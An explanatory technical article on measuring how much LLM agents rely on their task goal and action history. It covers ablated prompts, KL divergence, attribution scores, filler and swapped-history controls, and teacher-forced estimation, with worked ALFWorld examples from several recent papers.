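# Measuring how much an LLM agent depends on its goal and history: prompt ablation, KL divergence and attribution scores

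## What an agent's history is and what it means to depend on it

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions in some environment, such as a website, a file system or a simulated house. At each step, the program assembles a text called the prompt, and the model continues it with a response that contains an action. The prompt holds an instruction that states the task and, usually, a record of what the agent has already seen and done. One way to measure how strongly the model's choice depends on the instruction and the record is to delete them from the prompt, compare the model's output probabilities with and without them, and score which of the deleted passages raised the probability of the action the agent took. Researchers use such measurements to diagnose agents that lose track of their task when it is long, and in at least one case to train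 them.

### The prompt at one step

ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, shows how the loop runs. The simulator returns a sentence about where the agent is and what it sees. The program puts that sentence in the prompt with a list of the actions the simulator accepts. The model writes a few lines of reasoning and then one action, such as "go to desk 1". The simulator carries out the action and returns a new sentence. The program adds the old sentence and the action to the record, and the loop repeats until the agent completes the task or reaches the step limit.

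Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *STAPO*, a paper on training such agents by reinforcement learning, write the prompt at step $t$ as

$$c_t = (p, g, h_t, s_t)$$

The system prompt $p$ sets out the agent's role and the general rules. The task goal $g$ states what the agent must achieve in this episode. The history $h_t = (s_1, a_1, \ldots, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ lists past observations and actions, and the current observation $s_t$ is what the environment has just returned. Together they make up the full prompt. The formula for $h_t$ includes every past step, but the ALFWorld prompt that Qi and colleagues use contains only the most recent ones, so "history" here means the part of the past that the prompt still includes. The model has no other memory between steps, so an event that has dropped out of the prompt can no longer directly influence the choice of action.

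Fox and Tishby (2015), in *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents*, distinguish reactive agents, which base their actions only on the most recent observation, from retentive agents, which can also draw on a memory that they update with every observation. They also show that a retentive agent can be rewritten as a reactive one in a modified environment, where it puts its memory into external storage and reads it back as part of the next observation. An LLM agent works in much the same way, because the model responds to a single text that includes the agent's history. *DecArena* (2026), a study of collaboration among many agents, includes agents with and without a history. Its "Reflex + History" agent is its "Reflex" agent with a record of earlier messages, choices and errors added to the prompt, which should help it to stop forwarding the same request to the same neighbour.

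Most LLM agents keep the history by default. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) observes that the full record is sufficient by construction, since nobody has deliberately removed anything, but that the model has to find the useful parts in an ever longer text. It may fail to find them.

### The cd and the desklamp

Qi and colleagues use the term "trajectory neglect" for an agent losing track of its goal and past steps partway through a task. They illustrate it with a failed ALFWorld episode in which a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, has the goal "look at cd under the desklamp". The model had already been trained with GiGPO, an earlier reinforcement learning method.

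By step 21 the agent has picked up cd 1 from a shelf. It examines the disc, goes to desk 1, finds a cellphone and two credit cards there, and leaves for the bed at step 23. Qi and colleagues class this as neglect of the goal. At step 34 the agent is at a shelf that holds another disc, cd 2. It issues the action "look at cd 2", and the simulator returns "Nothing happens." It repeats the action at step 35 and gets the same result. Shortly afterwards it goes back to desk 2, which it had visited around step 25. Qi and colleagues class these moves as neglect of the history.

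The reading is plausible. A person who had the goal in mind would look for a lamp, and would try a different action if they remembered the last half-minute. At step 35 the current observation is only "Nothing happens", so the information about which action failed is in the history, on the previous line.

Still, none of this proves neglect. No observation from steps 21 to 25 mentions a desklamp, so the agent still had to find one, and the trip to the bed could have been clumsy searching. The written reasoning at step 23 omits the lamp, which is some evidence of neglect. But the reasoning at step 25 includes looking at the cd "under the desk 2", a garbled version of the goal, so the goal must have had some influence on that sentence. The return to desk 2 is even weaker evidence, because the two visits are a dozen steps apart and the earlier one may have left the window by then.

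The repeated look at cd 2 is the most interesting case, because the agent repeated the action even though its reasoning at step 35 listed the first look among the previous actions. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) describe a similar "knowing-doing gap" in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They tested Gemma2 models on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of several buttons with unknown average payoffs. The models wrote a correct rationale 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases they chose the best option they had tried so far, regardless of what the rationale implied.

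Repetition can even be a sign of strong dependence on the history. In another experiment, Schmied and colleagues wrote artificial histories that repeated one action up to 100 times and recorded what the model did next. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent past action 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time. In a model with this bias, a record containing "look at cd 2" makes another "look at cd 2" more likely. This may not be what happened at step 35, because the bias grew with the number of repetitions and the record there contained only one earlier look. But the behaviour alone is consistent with both too little influence from the history and too much influence of the wrong kind. To tell these apart, we need to know what the model would have done without the record.

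### Probabilities, divergence and attribution

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens written so far. Suppose the agent has written "go to" and the next token is "desk" with probability 0.7, "shelf" with 0.2 or "bed" with 0.1. (These numbers and those in the rest of this subsection are invented.) The probability of a longer string is the product of its token probabilities, so if "2" has probability 0.5 after "desk", then "desk 2" has probability 0.35.

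Over a long response such products become very small, so researchers add log-probabilities instead. Here ln 0.7 + ln 0.5 = −0.36 − 0.69 = −1.05. A log-probability of zero means certainty, and lower values mean less likely text.

An ablated prompt is the full prompt with some part removed or replaced. Let $P$ be the model's distribution over the next token under the full prompt and $Q$ its distribution under the ablated one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, weighted by the first distribution:

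$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\, \ln \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal. For example, deleting the history might change the probabilities of desk, shelf and bed from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The three terms are then 0.39, −0.08 and −0.11, and the divergence is 0.20 nats. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.23 nats, because the divergence is not symmetric.

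An attribution score measures how much one part of the prompt raised or lowered the probability of the chosen action. The simplest method is leave-one-out, which removes one part, keeps the rest, and records the change in log-probability. Suppose the agent chose "desk", which had probability 0.7 under the full prompt and 0.5 without the task goal. The goal's score is ln 0.7 − ln 0.5 = +0.34. If removing the line about an earlier visit to the desk raises the probability from 0.7 to 0.8, that line's score is −0.13, which is negative because the line made the agent less likely to choose the desk.

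The two measures can give different results because attribution considers only one action, while the divergence considers all of them. An ablation that leaves "desk" at 0.7 but swaps the probabilities of "shelf" and "bed" produces a divergence of 0.07 nats and an attribution score of zero for "desk".

### Three meanings of dependence

"The agent depends on its history" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

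*Sensitivity* means that the output distribution changes when the goal or the history is removed from the prompt. The KL divergence between the output distributions under the full and ablated prompts measures this change, and attribution scores show how much each part of the prompt affects the action the agent chose. Sensitivity is a weak kind of dependence, because deleting a history also shortens the prompt, alters its format and hides that an episode is already under way, and a model may respond to any of these. For example, an agent might tend to search drawers whenever its prompt contains any record and shelves whenever it contains none. Its divergence would be high even though the details of the record make no difference.

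*Informational dependence* means that the output varies with the content of the goal or history, and not merely with its presence. To detect it, one has to leave a history in place and change what is in it. For the desklamp agent one could rewrite step 34 so that the failed action was "open drawer 1", and see whether "look at cd 2" becomes more or less probable at step 35. There is a matching quantity in information theory. Fox and Tishby measure how far a reactive agent's actions depend on its observations by their mutual information, which equals the average KL divergence of the agent's behaviour after a particular observation from its mean behaviour across all of them. With the history $H$ in the observation's place, and the goal and current observation fixed, this reads

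$$I(H; A) = \mathbb{E}_{h}\big[\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid h) \,\|\, \bar{\pi}\big) \big]$$

where $A$ is the action, $\pi(\cdot \mid h)$ the agent's distribution over actions given history $h$, and $\bar{\pi}$ the average of those distributions over histories. The agent with the drawers and shelves scores zero, since it behaves alike under every history. The baseline makes the difference: an average over actual histories has replaced the output under a prompt with a hole in it.

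Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, ran an experiment of this sort on agents that tidy a small file system. The agent must archive unlocked log files and leave locked ones alone. Background events toggle the locks, and the agent sees which file changed but not its new state, so it has to work out the current state from the record. For each of two models, the experimenters took 150 decision points and continued each one in two versions, with and without one further toggle in the latest observation. The toggle locked the file in half of the cases and unlocked it in the other half. Their score, which they call update sensitivity, runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the agent moves the file less often after locking and more often after unlocking. An agent that simply avoided any file just mentioned would score near zero, because it would gain in one half roughly what it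 lost in the other. To score well, it has to combine the latest observation with the history. The two models scored 0.07 and 0.11 when they had their earlier notes in the prompt but did no fresh reasoning before acting, and 0.33 and 0.31 when they reasoned first. The evidence often did not affect the action, even though all of it was in the prompt in every condition.

An agent *needs* its goal or history if it performs worse when run without it. Probabilities at single steps are not enough to establish this, so one has to run whole episodes with and without it and compare the results, as *DecArena* does with its two Reflex agents.

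Removing an agent's history can change its behaviour without clearly hurting its performance. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports an experiment that removed the record of already validated candidates from an agent's prompt. Reasoning models with the record avoided uncertain candidates. Without it, the agent accepted about as much uncertainty as a Thompson sampler, a standard statistical method that picks options at random according to how likely each is to be the best. The effects on performance were mixed and varied greatly between datasets, and there were only seven datasets.

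Chittepu and colleagues tested only whether an agent needs its history. They replaced the raw history with a compact state, which a short program updates at each step, and measured whether the same agent still succeeded. The mean length of the model's input fell by up to 71% in ALFWorld and 57% in ScienceWorld, a text environment with science tasks. The success rate was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to +5.3. Those agents did not need the full text of their history, though they may well have needed what the program kept.

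The same paper proves a bound for tasks that end in either success or failure. When an agent acts on a reduced history, its probability of success drops by at most the difference between its action distributions and those of the full-history agent, summed over the episode. The extreme case is an agent that sees only the current observation. So if deleting the history barely changes the distributions at any step, the agent cannot have needed it much to succeed. Large changes allow for a large loss but do not imply one, because most tasks can be completed in more than one way.

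### Origins in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation faced this problem before agents did. A document-level translation system receives the neighbouring sentences along with the one it has to translate, and Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, pointed out that a model which can use this context need not do so. Given "The Church is merciful" and then "It always welcomes the misguided lamb", a German translation needs the feminine pronoun "sie", because "Kirche" is feminine; their ordinary context-aware model wrote "es", just like a model that never saw the first sentence. To measure usage they introduced conditional cross-mutual information (CXMI), which they estimate over $N$ test sentences as

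$$\mathrm{CXMI} \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \frac{q(y_i \mid x_i, C_i)}{q(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

where $x_i$ is the source sentence, $y_i$ the reference translation and $C_i$ the context. The same model $q$ appears above and below the line, so only the context differs. The value is positive when context makes the reference translation more probable, and it can be negative; KL divergence averages a log-ratio of the same form over the model's own distribution, and cannot. In models without pretraining, the first sentence of context brought the largest gain, and on the source side longer contexts even reduced usage. A follow-up, *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021), extended the measure from whole corpora to single sentences and words.

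None of this shows which part of the context made the difference. Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) added that step in *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation*, with a procedure called PECoRe. It takes a translation that a model wrote with context, scores the same words again without the context, and marks the words where the two distributions differ unusually. It then attributes each marked word to cues in the context. For choosing which words to mark, KL divergence matched or beat measures that consider only the probability of the word itself. In one example, the model translated "they", meaning the king and Madam Elizabeth, as the feminine "elles", and PECoRe traced the error to "mob of market women" in the previous sentence. Qi and colleagues, who cite neither line of work, applied a similar pair of measures to agents. They compute the KL divergence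 between the full prompt and a prompt without goal and history, and attribution scores for the trajectory, meaning the goal and history together. They calculate the two separately and report their averages side by side, rather than using the divergence to select which words to explain, as PECoRe does.

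## Building the prompt with the goal and history removed

To compare an agent's output with and without its goal and history, one first has to write a second prompt that lacks them. Qi and colleagues define this trajectory-blind prompt as

$$(c_t)_{\setminus\mathcal{T}} = (p, \varnothing, \varnothing, s_t)$$

where the two empty slots replace the task goal $g$ and the history $h_t$. The formula makes the operation look simple, but a prompt is a passage of English. Somebody has to decide which sentences to cut, what to do with sentences that referred to them, and whether to put anything in the gap. Each of these decisions can change the divergence.

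### What the blind prompt still contains

Qi and colleagues print full and blind templates for three environments, ALFWorld, WebShop and a search task. WebShop is a simulated online shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description. In the search task, the agent uses a search engine to answer factual questions.

| Part of the prompt | ALFWorld and WebShop, full | ALFWorld and WebShop, blind | Search, full | Search, blind |
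|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's role | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Task goal or question | yes | no | yes | no |
| Number of steps already taken | yes | no | yes | no |
| History | most recent steps | no | past queries and results | no |
| Current step number | yes | yes | no | no |
| Current observation | yes | yes | no separate slot | no |
| Available actions | yes | yes | search or answer | search or answer |
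| Instructions on reasoning and format | yes | yes | yes | yes |

At step 35 of the desklamp episode, the blind prompt would describe the model as an expert agent in a household environment and list the step number, the current observation ("Nothing happens") and the actions the simulator accepts.

The step number still reveals how many steps the agent has taken, which the deleted sentence stated, so the model can infer that an episode is well under way. The list of admissible actions reveals more. ALFWorld offers "heat egg 1 with microwave 1" only when the agent is at the microwave holding the egg, so a model given this option can infer that it has picked up an egg and guess the task. At such a step, the blind prompt may well lead to the same action as the full prompt. The divergence will then be small even if the agent normally follows its goal closely.

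In WebShop, the current page can reveal part of the goal even when the prompt omits it. For example, a page of search results for men's shirts shows roughly what the customer wants. Removing the history does hide some facts, such as whether the agent has clicked on a colour, because the product page looks the same before and after the click. The blind template also still includes the instruction to consider which action best advances "the shopping goal", although it no longer contains a goal.

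The divergence therefore measures what the goal and history add to the step number, the observation and the action list. It understates their total contribution by an amount that depends on how much the environment reveals about them. A higher divergence in WebShop than in ALFWorld could just mean that WebShop's observations reveal less.

The goal can even remain word for word in the ablated prompt. *GiGPO-Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-ALFWorld*, langfeng01's public page for a model trained with GiGPO, lists two prompt templates, one of them for steps without a history. That template has no slot for the task because ALFWorld's opening observation already includes it. At step 1, removing the goal and the history would leave the goal in the current observation. At step 2, the opening observation is part of the history, so removing only the goal sentence may still leave the goal there. Searching the ablated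 prompt for the goal's wording would catch both cases.

The templates also differ in ways unrelated to the goal or history. The full ALFWorld prompt has "embodied" where the blind one has "Embodied", and the blind WebShop prompt lacks a colon before the observation. These differences probably matter little, but any effect they have counts towards the divergence.

### Search prompts and the history window

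In the search task, the blind prompt contains nothing about the episode. Removing the goal removes the question. Removing the history removes all retrieved evidence, because the full template has no separate slot for the current observation and puts the newest search results in the history with the older ones. The remaining text is the same for every question and every step, and it tells the agent to answer "the given question" without including the question.

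A model is unlikely to produce a low divergence here unless it ignores its whole input. An agent that read only the newest document would still appear to depend strongly on its history. Testing whether a search agent uses its earlier steps requires keeping the question and the newest results in both prompts and deleting only the older results from the ablated one.

Qi and colleagues apply the same masking to agents that act on images, for example in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The masking removes the goal, the past actions and all earlier frames, but keeps the current frame. This is closer to the ALFWorld case than to the search case.

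In ALFWorld and WebShop, the test covers only the recent steps that the full prompt includes. In the desklamp episode, the model's reasoning at step 35 lists exactly two previous actions, as one would expect from a window of two steps. At step 37 the agent decides to return to desk 2. With such a short window, neither the full prompt nor the reduced one mentions its earlier visit, so comparing them cannot show whether the model would have used that information. A longer window might prevent such returns, but training the model to use its prompt better would not.

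### Removing the goal, the history or both

A trajectory-blind prompt cannot show whether the goal or the history was responsible for a change, because it lacks both. A two-by-two design separates them with four prompts: one with both, one with only the goal, one with only the history and one with neither. Let $\ell_{gh}$ be the log-probability of the chosen action, where $g$ is 1 if the prompt contains the goal and 0 if not, and $h$ does the same for the history. The goal's effect is $\ell_{11} - \ell_{01}$ when the history is present and $\ell_{10} - \ell_{00}$ when it is absent. The difference between these two effects is called the interaction:

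$$I = \ell_{11} - \ell_{01} - \ell_{10} + \ell_{00}$$

If the interaction is zero, the two effects add up, but in agent tasks they often will not. A history in which the agent picks up a cd and then goes from desk to desk hints at the goal, so deleting only the goal may change little. Deleting only the history may also change little if the goal and the current observation are enough to choose the next action. Two separate ablations would then suggest that the agent depends on neither, because the loss appears only when both are missing. In this case the interaction is negative.

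The interaction can also be positive. Suppose the task is to heat an egg and put it on the countertop, and the agent has just heated the egg and reached the countertop. It needs the history to know that the egg is hot and the goal to know that the egg belongs there. Neither makes the right action much more likely without the other.

Qi and colleagues trained agents with rewards computed by removing the goal, the history or both from the prompt. The reward that removed both produced the most successful agents, and removing only the history worked better than removing only the goal. They concluded that the history is more critical than the goal for long tasks. The experiment does not quite support this, because it compares what agents learn from different rewards. If the agents already followed their goal fairly well, rewarding them for depending on it would have taught them little, however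 important the goal was.

A researcher who wants to know which past step mattered has to remove steps one at a time. This requires a separate prompt for each step and leaves gaps in the history, such as an agent holding a cd that it never picked up. It also understates the influence of information that occurs twice. If two lines both show that an action failed, deleting either one leaves the same information in the other.

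### The out-of-distribution objection

Deletion is the simplest way to remove text, and Qi and colleagues use it throughout. The main objection is that it creates prompts unlike any the agent receives in normal use, where it always has a task. If the task is deleted but the prompt still gives the step number as 35, the agent's output may change because the prompt is strange rather than because the information is missing. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, meaning that they differ in kind from the model's training data.

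This problem has a longer history in image classification, where researchers usually "remove" part of a picture by painting over it. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that masking a small part of an image, whichever part it was, could make convolutional networks output the wrong class. The networks seemed to rely on the pattern of the mask instead of what remained visible. LIME, a popular attribution method that removes pieces of the input and records the effect, then gave explanations indistinguishable from random ones.

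Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a brain-scan classifier that correctly identifies a tumour and then changes its answer to "healthy" when irrelevant regions are blacked out, even though the tumour is still visible. They measure the bias as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\mathrm{Class}(f(x'))\big] \,\Big\|\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Class}(f(x))\big]\Big)$$

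where $f$ is the model, $x$ a clean input and $x'$ an ablated one. Each expectation is simply how often the model predicts each class. The formula looks worryingly like the one that Qi and colleagues use. In one paper, a divergence between outputs on clean and ablated inputs is an artefact to be rid of, and in the other it is a sign that the agent is using its context.

The two methods differ in when they average. Sridhar and colleagues average the predictions over a whole dataset before comparing them, so individual predictions can change without affecting the result as long as the overall frequencies stay the same. Qi and colleagues compare the outputs at each step and then average the differences. One could use the first approach to check the second by counting how often the agent chooses each type of action under the full and blind prompts. If the blind prompt turned a third of all actions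 into "look" or "inventory", one would suspect a general reaction to missing text, but this would not prove it, because an agent without a goal has good reason to look around.

The problem also affects text. Sridhar and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions with up to 90% of the words replaced by a placeholder. They found that the severity of the bias depends strongly on how much of the input is missing. If an agent's history grows with every step, deleting it removes a larger share of the prompt each time. A rise in divergence over the episode could therefore come partly from the larger deletions.

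Their remedy is a small linear correction, fitted so that the outputs on ablated inputs match the model's predictions on clean ones. It works well for explaining classifiers but is unsuitable here because it would remove some of the difference being measured.

Some of the difference in divergence between models may also come from how familiar each is with the blind prompt. The no-history template that langfeng01 lists is similar to the blind ALFWorld prompt, apart from the step number, so an agent trained with GiGPO has probably seen prompts of roughly this form, though with the task in the opening observation. An agent trained with STAPO has also been trained on the blind prompts themselves, because its reward and one of its penalties use them. The base model has had neither kind of training.

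### Filler and swapped histories

Replacing the removed text with filler of equal length preserves the prompt's length and the position of every later token. If deleting the history changes the output but replacing it with filler does not, the output probably did not depend on the history's content.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, found almost exactly this pattern. They studied agents that store experience from earlier tasks and retrieve it for new ones, so the text in question came from other episodes. Some of it was raw, meaning complete trajectories, and some was condensed into general advice. They compared outright removal with several substitutes:

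- an empty section that kept its heading
- unrelated text of the same kind
- for trajectories, the same steps in random order
- for advice, a corrupted version or a string of meaningless symbols

With ReasoningBank, a framework that provides only condensed advice, removing the advice lowered the success rate on all four groups of web tasks. Replacing it with corrupted advice, irrelevant advice or even meaningless symbols did hardly any harm, and sometimes success rose slightly. Having a block of text in that place seems to have helped, whatever it contained, so the drop after removal does not by itself show that the agent used the advice. By contrast, in the frameworks that used raw trajectories, replacing them with trajectories from unrelated tasks was about as damaging as removing them, at least on most tasks. Zhao and colleagues measured success, not output probabilities, but a divergence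 between prompts with and without the advice could also be mistaken for evidence that the agent used what the advice said.

However, filler is hard to make neutral. A string of symbols is at least as strange as a gap, and the placeholder that produced missingness bias in Llama was a kind of filler. Ordinary-looking filler always means something. For example, a history that repeats "Nothing happens" ten times implies that the model's last ten actions failed.

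A swapped history avoids both problems, at least when the history is considered by itself. The experimenter replaces the agent's own record with a real one from another episode, ideally of the same length and from the same environment. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) did this with agents that save notes to files, which they need once the program has replaced the rest of their context. At the first replacement, the experimenters split each run into three copies. One kept its notes, one got blank files, and one got notes of matching length from another task in the same environment. They held everything else fixed and let each copy continue. Blank notes lowered the success rate by an average of 14.1 percentage points across four environments, and swapped notes lowered it by 11.5.

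Most of the harm therefore remained when the agent had notes of the right length and kind, which is good evidence that their content mattered. The 2.6-point gap between the two conditions is harder to interpret, because notes from another task may contain useful facts about the environment but can also mislead the agent. A swap removes correct information and adds incorrect information at the same time.

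There are two ways to choose the donor record, which *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes for single words. Deleting "is" from "This movie is great" leaves an ungrammatical sentence, so one can sample a replacement from a background distribution instead, either requiring it to fit the remaining words or drawing it independently of them. For the desklamp agent at step 35, a donor that fits would end with an action after which nothing happens. The prompt would read naturally, but it would still reveal that the last action had failed, which is part of the information one meant to remove. An independent donor might end with the agent opening a fridge in a kitchen. This breaks the link between past and present, as one argument from causality says removal should, but a model might respond to the contradiction between them.

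No choice of donor is perfect, but averaging over several reduces the influence of any one record. We can also use the same sample of donors to estimate the mutual information between history and action. Both calculations use recorded steps, so each extra donor requires another pass through the model but no new episodes.

A narrow question can sometimes be answered while leaving nearly all of the history unchanged. *ReplayLens* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) edits one relationship at a time in an agent's stored record of actions and the scores they received. Swapping scores between actions changed the decisions of the language models tested, but moving intact pairs of action and score to other positions did not. The models were therefore responding to which score belonged to which action, which deleting the record could not have shown.

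### Replay pairing and its controls

*Plans Fade Fast* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) examines how long a written plan continues to affect an agent. This matters in practice because many programs delete or summarise old messages to save space, and a plan is usually among the oldest. The paper is useful here mainly for its controls, including the ones that failed.

Mehta and Datta's method, replay pairing, compares two conditions. In condition A, the program prompts an ALFWorld agent to list its planned steps before its second action and keeps the request and the answer in the history. In condition B, the program replays the same observations, thoughts and actions but omits the request and the plan. It runs the model on this shortened history and discards the output, so both conditions follow the same path. Just before each action, Mehta and Datta compare the model's internal states in the two conditions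 using cosine distance, which is zero when two vectors point in the same direction. This distance describes how differently the model processes the two prompts and need not correspond to a difference in output probabilities.

In Llama-3.1-70B, averaged over 80 tasks and 15 layers, the distance fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. The pattern was the same for all six types of task. In the 8-billion-parameter version, tested on 20 tasks, the distance fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

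Mehta and Datta do not conclude that the plan loses most of its influence after one action, because the two histories differ in length, token positions and conversational structure as well as in the plan. More importantly, condition B contains thoughts that the agent wrote while it could see the plan. If the agent thinks "as planned, I will now go to the fridge", that sentence goes into both histories. The drop could therefore mean that the plan matters less at the second action, or that B now contains part of the plan. Separating these explanations would require controls that the study does not include, such as filler of equal length or a shuffled plan. The histories in STAPO's ALFWorld and WebShop prompts contain only observations and actions, so no thoughts can reveal the goal, though the agent did choose those actions with its goal in view.

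The leak was bad enough on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents to answer, that they threw the results out. An earlier version of their program had the agent write its plan and first action in a single response, then copied that response into B's history, so B contained the whole plan from the second measurement onwards. The distances fell here as well, which would have looked like a successful replication if no one had inspected the code.

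Reasoning models, which write long passages of thought before acting, make the leak worse. Mehta and Datta tried to stop it in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B by deleting the earlier reasoning from B's history but not from A's. The distance at layer 32 was then 0.0199 even before the plan existed, when it should have been zero. A standard replay with this model gave 0.023 at the same layer, at the second action after the plan. The two figures come from separate runs, so they cannot be subtracted, but an artefact nearly as large as the result leaves little to interpret. When they deleted the reasoning from both histories, the difference before the plan disappeared. The distance at the second action then averaged 0.0309, but this rests on only five pairs of runs, and the program that produced them has been lost.

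In Qwen3-32B, another reasoning model, the distance grew over the episode and reached about 0.13 at the latest steps, so plans do not always fade quickly. This was an exploratory set of 15 tasks with longer trajectories, and the difference might come from the model or from the length of the runs.

Mehta and Datta also looked for practical uses of the measure, with mixed results. A linear model could predict the distance on unseen tasks from the agent's internal state ($R^2 = 0.847$, against 0.575 from the number of steps alone), although they had chosen the layer using all the data. In 31 runs where a judge model found that the agent had strayed from its plan, the distance had usually fallen below 0.05 first, on average four to five steps earlier. But the distance tends to fall soon after the plan anyway, so the drop would often come first even if it didn't predict straying. Reinserting the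 plan during an episode brought no benefit, and neither did pushing the model's internal states in the direction associated with having the plan.

Finally, they tested what happens when a program really deletes old messages. Each condition had 150 runs of Llama-3.1-70B on 30 ALFWorld tasks.

| What the agent kept | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85 | 56.7% |
| System prompt and last four messages | 33 | 22.0% |
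| The same, plus the plan | 31 | 20.7% |
| The same as the second row, plus occasional reminders of the plan | 37 | 24.7% |

Removing the older messages greatly reduced the agents' performance, and keeping the plan did not help. The agents evidently needed something else from the record, perhaps the results of earlier searches. But the three shortened versions differed by only a handful of runs, and Mehta and Datta give no confidence intervals because the results for individual tasks have not survived. The shortened versions also contained different amounts of text, and the experiment used a different prompt from the replay study. The experiment cannot show how much of the loss in performance came from removing the plan, or whether the drop in internal distance was related to that loss.

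### Checks to run first

One test of the code that builds the ablated prompt is to run it with nothing removed and compare the result with that of the full prompt. The distance should be zero apart from rounding error. A second version of this test uses a step at which the text to be removed does not exist yet. In the main experiment of *Plans Fade Fast*, the distance before the plan was below $10^{-8}$, which shows that the replay itself added nothing to the distance. In the two-by-two design, removing the history at step 1 must have no effect, because there is no history yet. If the result is clearly above zero, either the code changes something else in the prompt or the computation varies from run to run.

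The other rule is to apply every edit except the removal under study to both prompts. If the ablated prompt has old reasoning stripped out, steps renumbered or an instruction reworded, the full prompt needs the same change. The easiest way is to make the ablated prompt by cutting pieces from the finished full prompt, instead of writing a second template by hand. A line-by-line comparison of the two should then show only the intended deletions. This comparison would have revealed the capital letter and the missing colon in STAPO's templates.

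The same rule offers a way to close the leaks. Removing the step number from both prompts keeps the model from using it in either. The agent acted on the original full prompt, so it is worth checking that the model still prefers the recorded action when given the edited one.

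## Computing the KL divergence between the two prompts

Once both prompts exist, the model has to process each of them so that we can compare its outputs. Qi and colleagues measure the difference as

$$R_{TA}(c_t, a_t) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(a_t \mid (c_t)_{\setminus\mathcal{T}})\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model, $c_t$ the full prompt, $(c_t)_{\setminus\mathcal{T}}$ the trajectory-blind prompt and $a_t$ the agent's response at step $t$. They call this quantity the trajectory-aware reward, because they also use it to train agents. The same model appears on both sides, so only the prompts differ.

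The formula refers to $a_t$, the one response the model wrote, but a KL divergence compares two distributions over every response it could have written. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) points out that an exact calculation would have to cover infinitely many strings. Researchers therefore estimate the divergence from a sample, and they have several ways of doing so.

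### Scoring a recorded response

The usual procedure starts from an episode that the agent has already completed:

1. Take one step, with its full prompt and the response the model wrote, which consists of the tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_M$.
2. Append the response to the full prompt, run the model once over the whole text, and read off its next-token distribution at each position of the response.
3. Append the same tokens to the ablated prompt and do the same.
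4. Compare the two distributions at each position, and add up or average the results.

This is called teacher forcing. The model generates no new text, and at every position its context contains the recorded tokens, even where it would have generated different ones. Because all the tokens are already known, a single forward pass (one run of the network over the text) covers the entire response.

In *Agent Behavior Maps*, Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026) use teacher forcing to compare 100 language models as agents. They take 500 recorded ALFWorld episodes, build each model's prompt from the recorded observations and actions, and compute the probability each model assigns to the next recorded action. Only the two models that produced the episodes need to run in the environment.

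To see why one recorded response is informative about a whole distribution, let $P$ be the distribution over complete responses under the full prompt and $Q$ the one under the ablated prompt. Each gives a response the product of its token probabilities, so the log-ratio of the two products is a sum:

$$\ln \frac{P(w_1, \ldots, w_M)}{Q(w_1, \ldots, w_M)} = \sum_{k=1}^{M} \ln \frac{P(w_k \mid w_{<k})}{Q(w_k \mid w_{<k})}$$

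Here $w_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before position $k$. Now average both sides over responses from $P$. The left side becomes the KL divergence between the two distributions over responses. For each term on the right, hold the earlier tokens fixed and average over $w_k$ first. This gives the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions after that prefix. Averaging over prefixes then gives the chain rule:

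$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{k} \mathbb{E}_{w_{<k} \sim P}\Big[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid w_{<k}) \,\big\|\, Q(\cdot \mid w_{<k})\big) \Big]$$

The KL divergence can be computed over responses of different lengths if the marker that ends a response counts as a token. After that marker, the two distributions are identical, so they add nothing to the divergence.

The prefixes in the chain rule are drawn from $P$, as are those of any response the agent writes under the full prompt. The sum of the token-level divergences along such a response is therefore an unbiased estimate (correct on average) of the divergence over responses.

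This holds only if the model wrote the response with the same settings that the experimenter uses for scoring. The setting most likely to differ is temperature, which makes the distribution sharper as it is lowered. In ALFWorld and WebShop, Qi and colleagues sample at temperature 1.0 during training and 0.4 in validation. A plain forward pass gives the distribution at 1.0, so for episodes recorded at 0.4 the experimenter should either rescale both distributions or report the mismatch. They validate their search agent at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most probable token. The divergence at a token is then zero if the most probable token is the same under both prompts and infinite if it is not, so the experimenter should score these episodes at a higher temperature.

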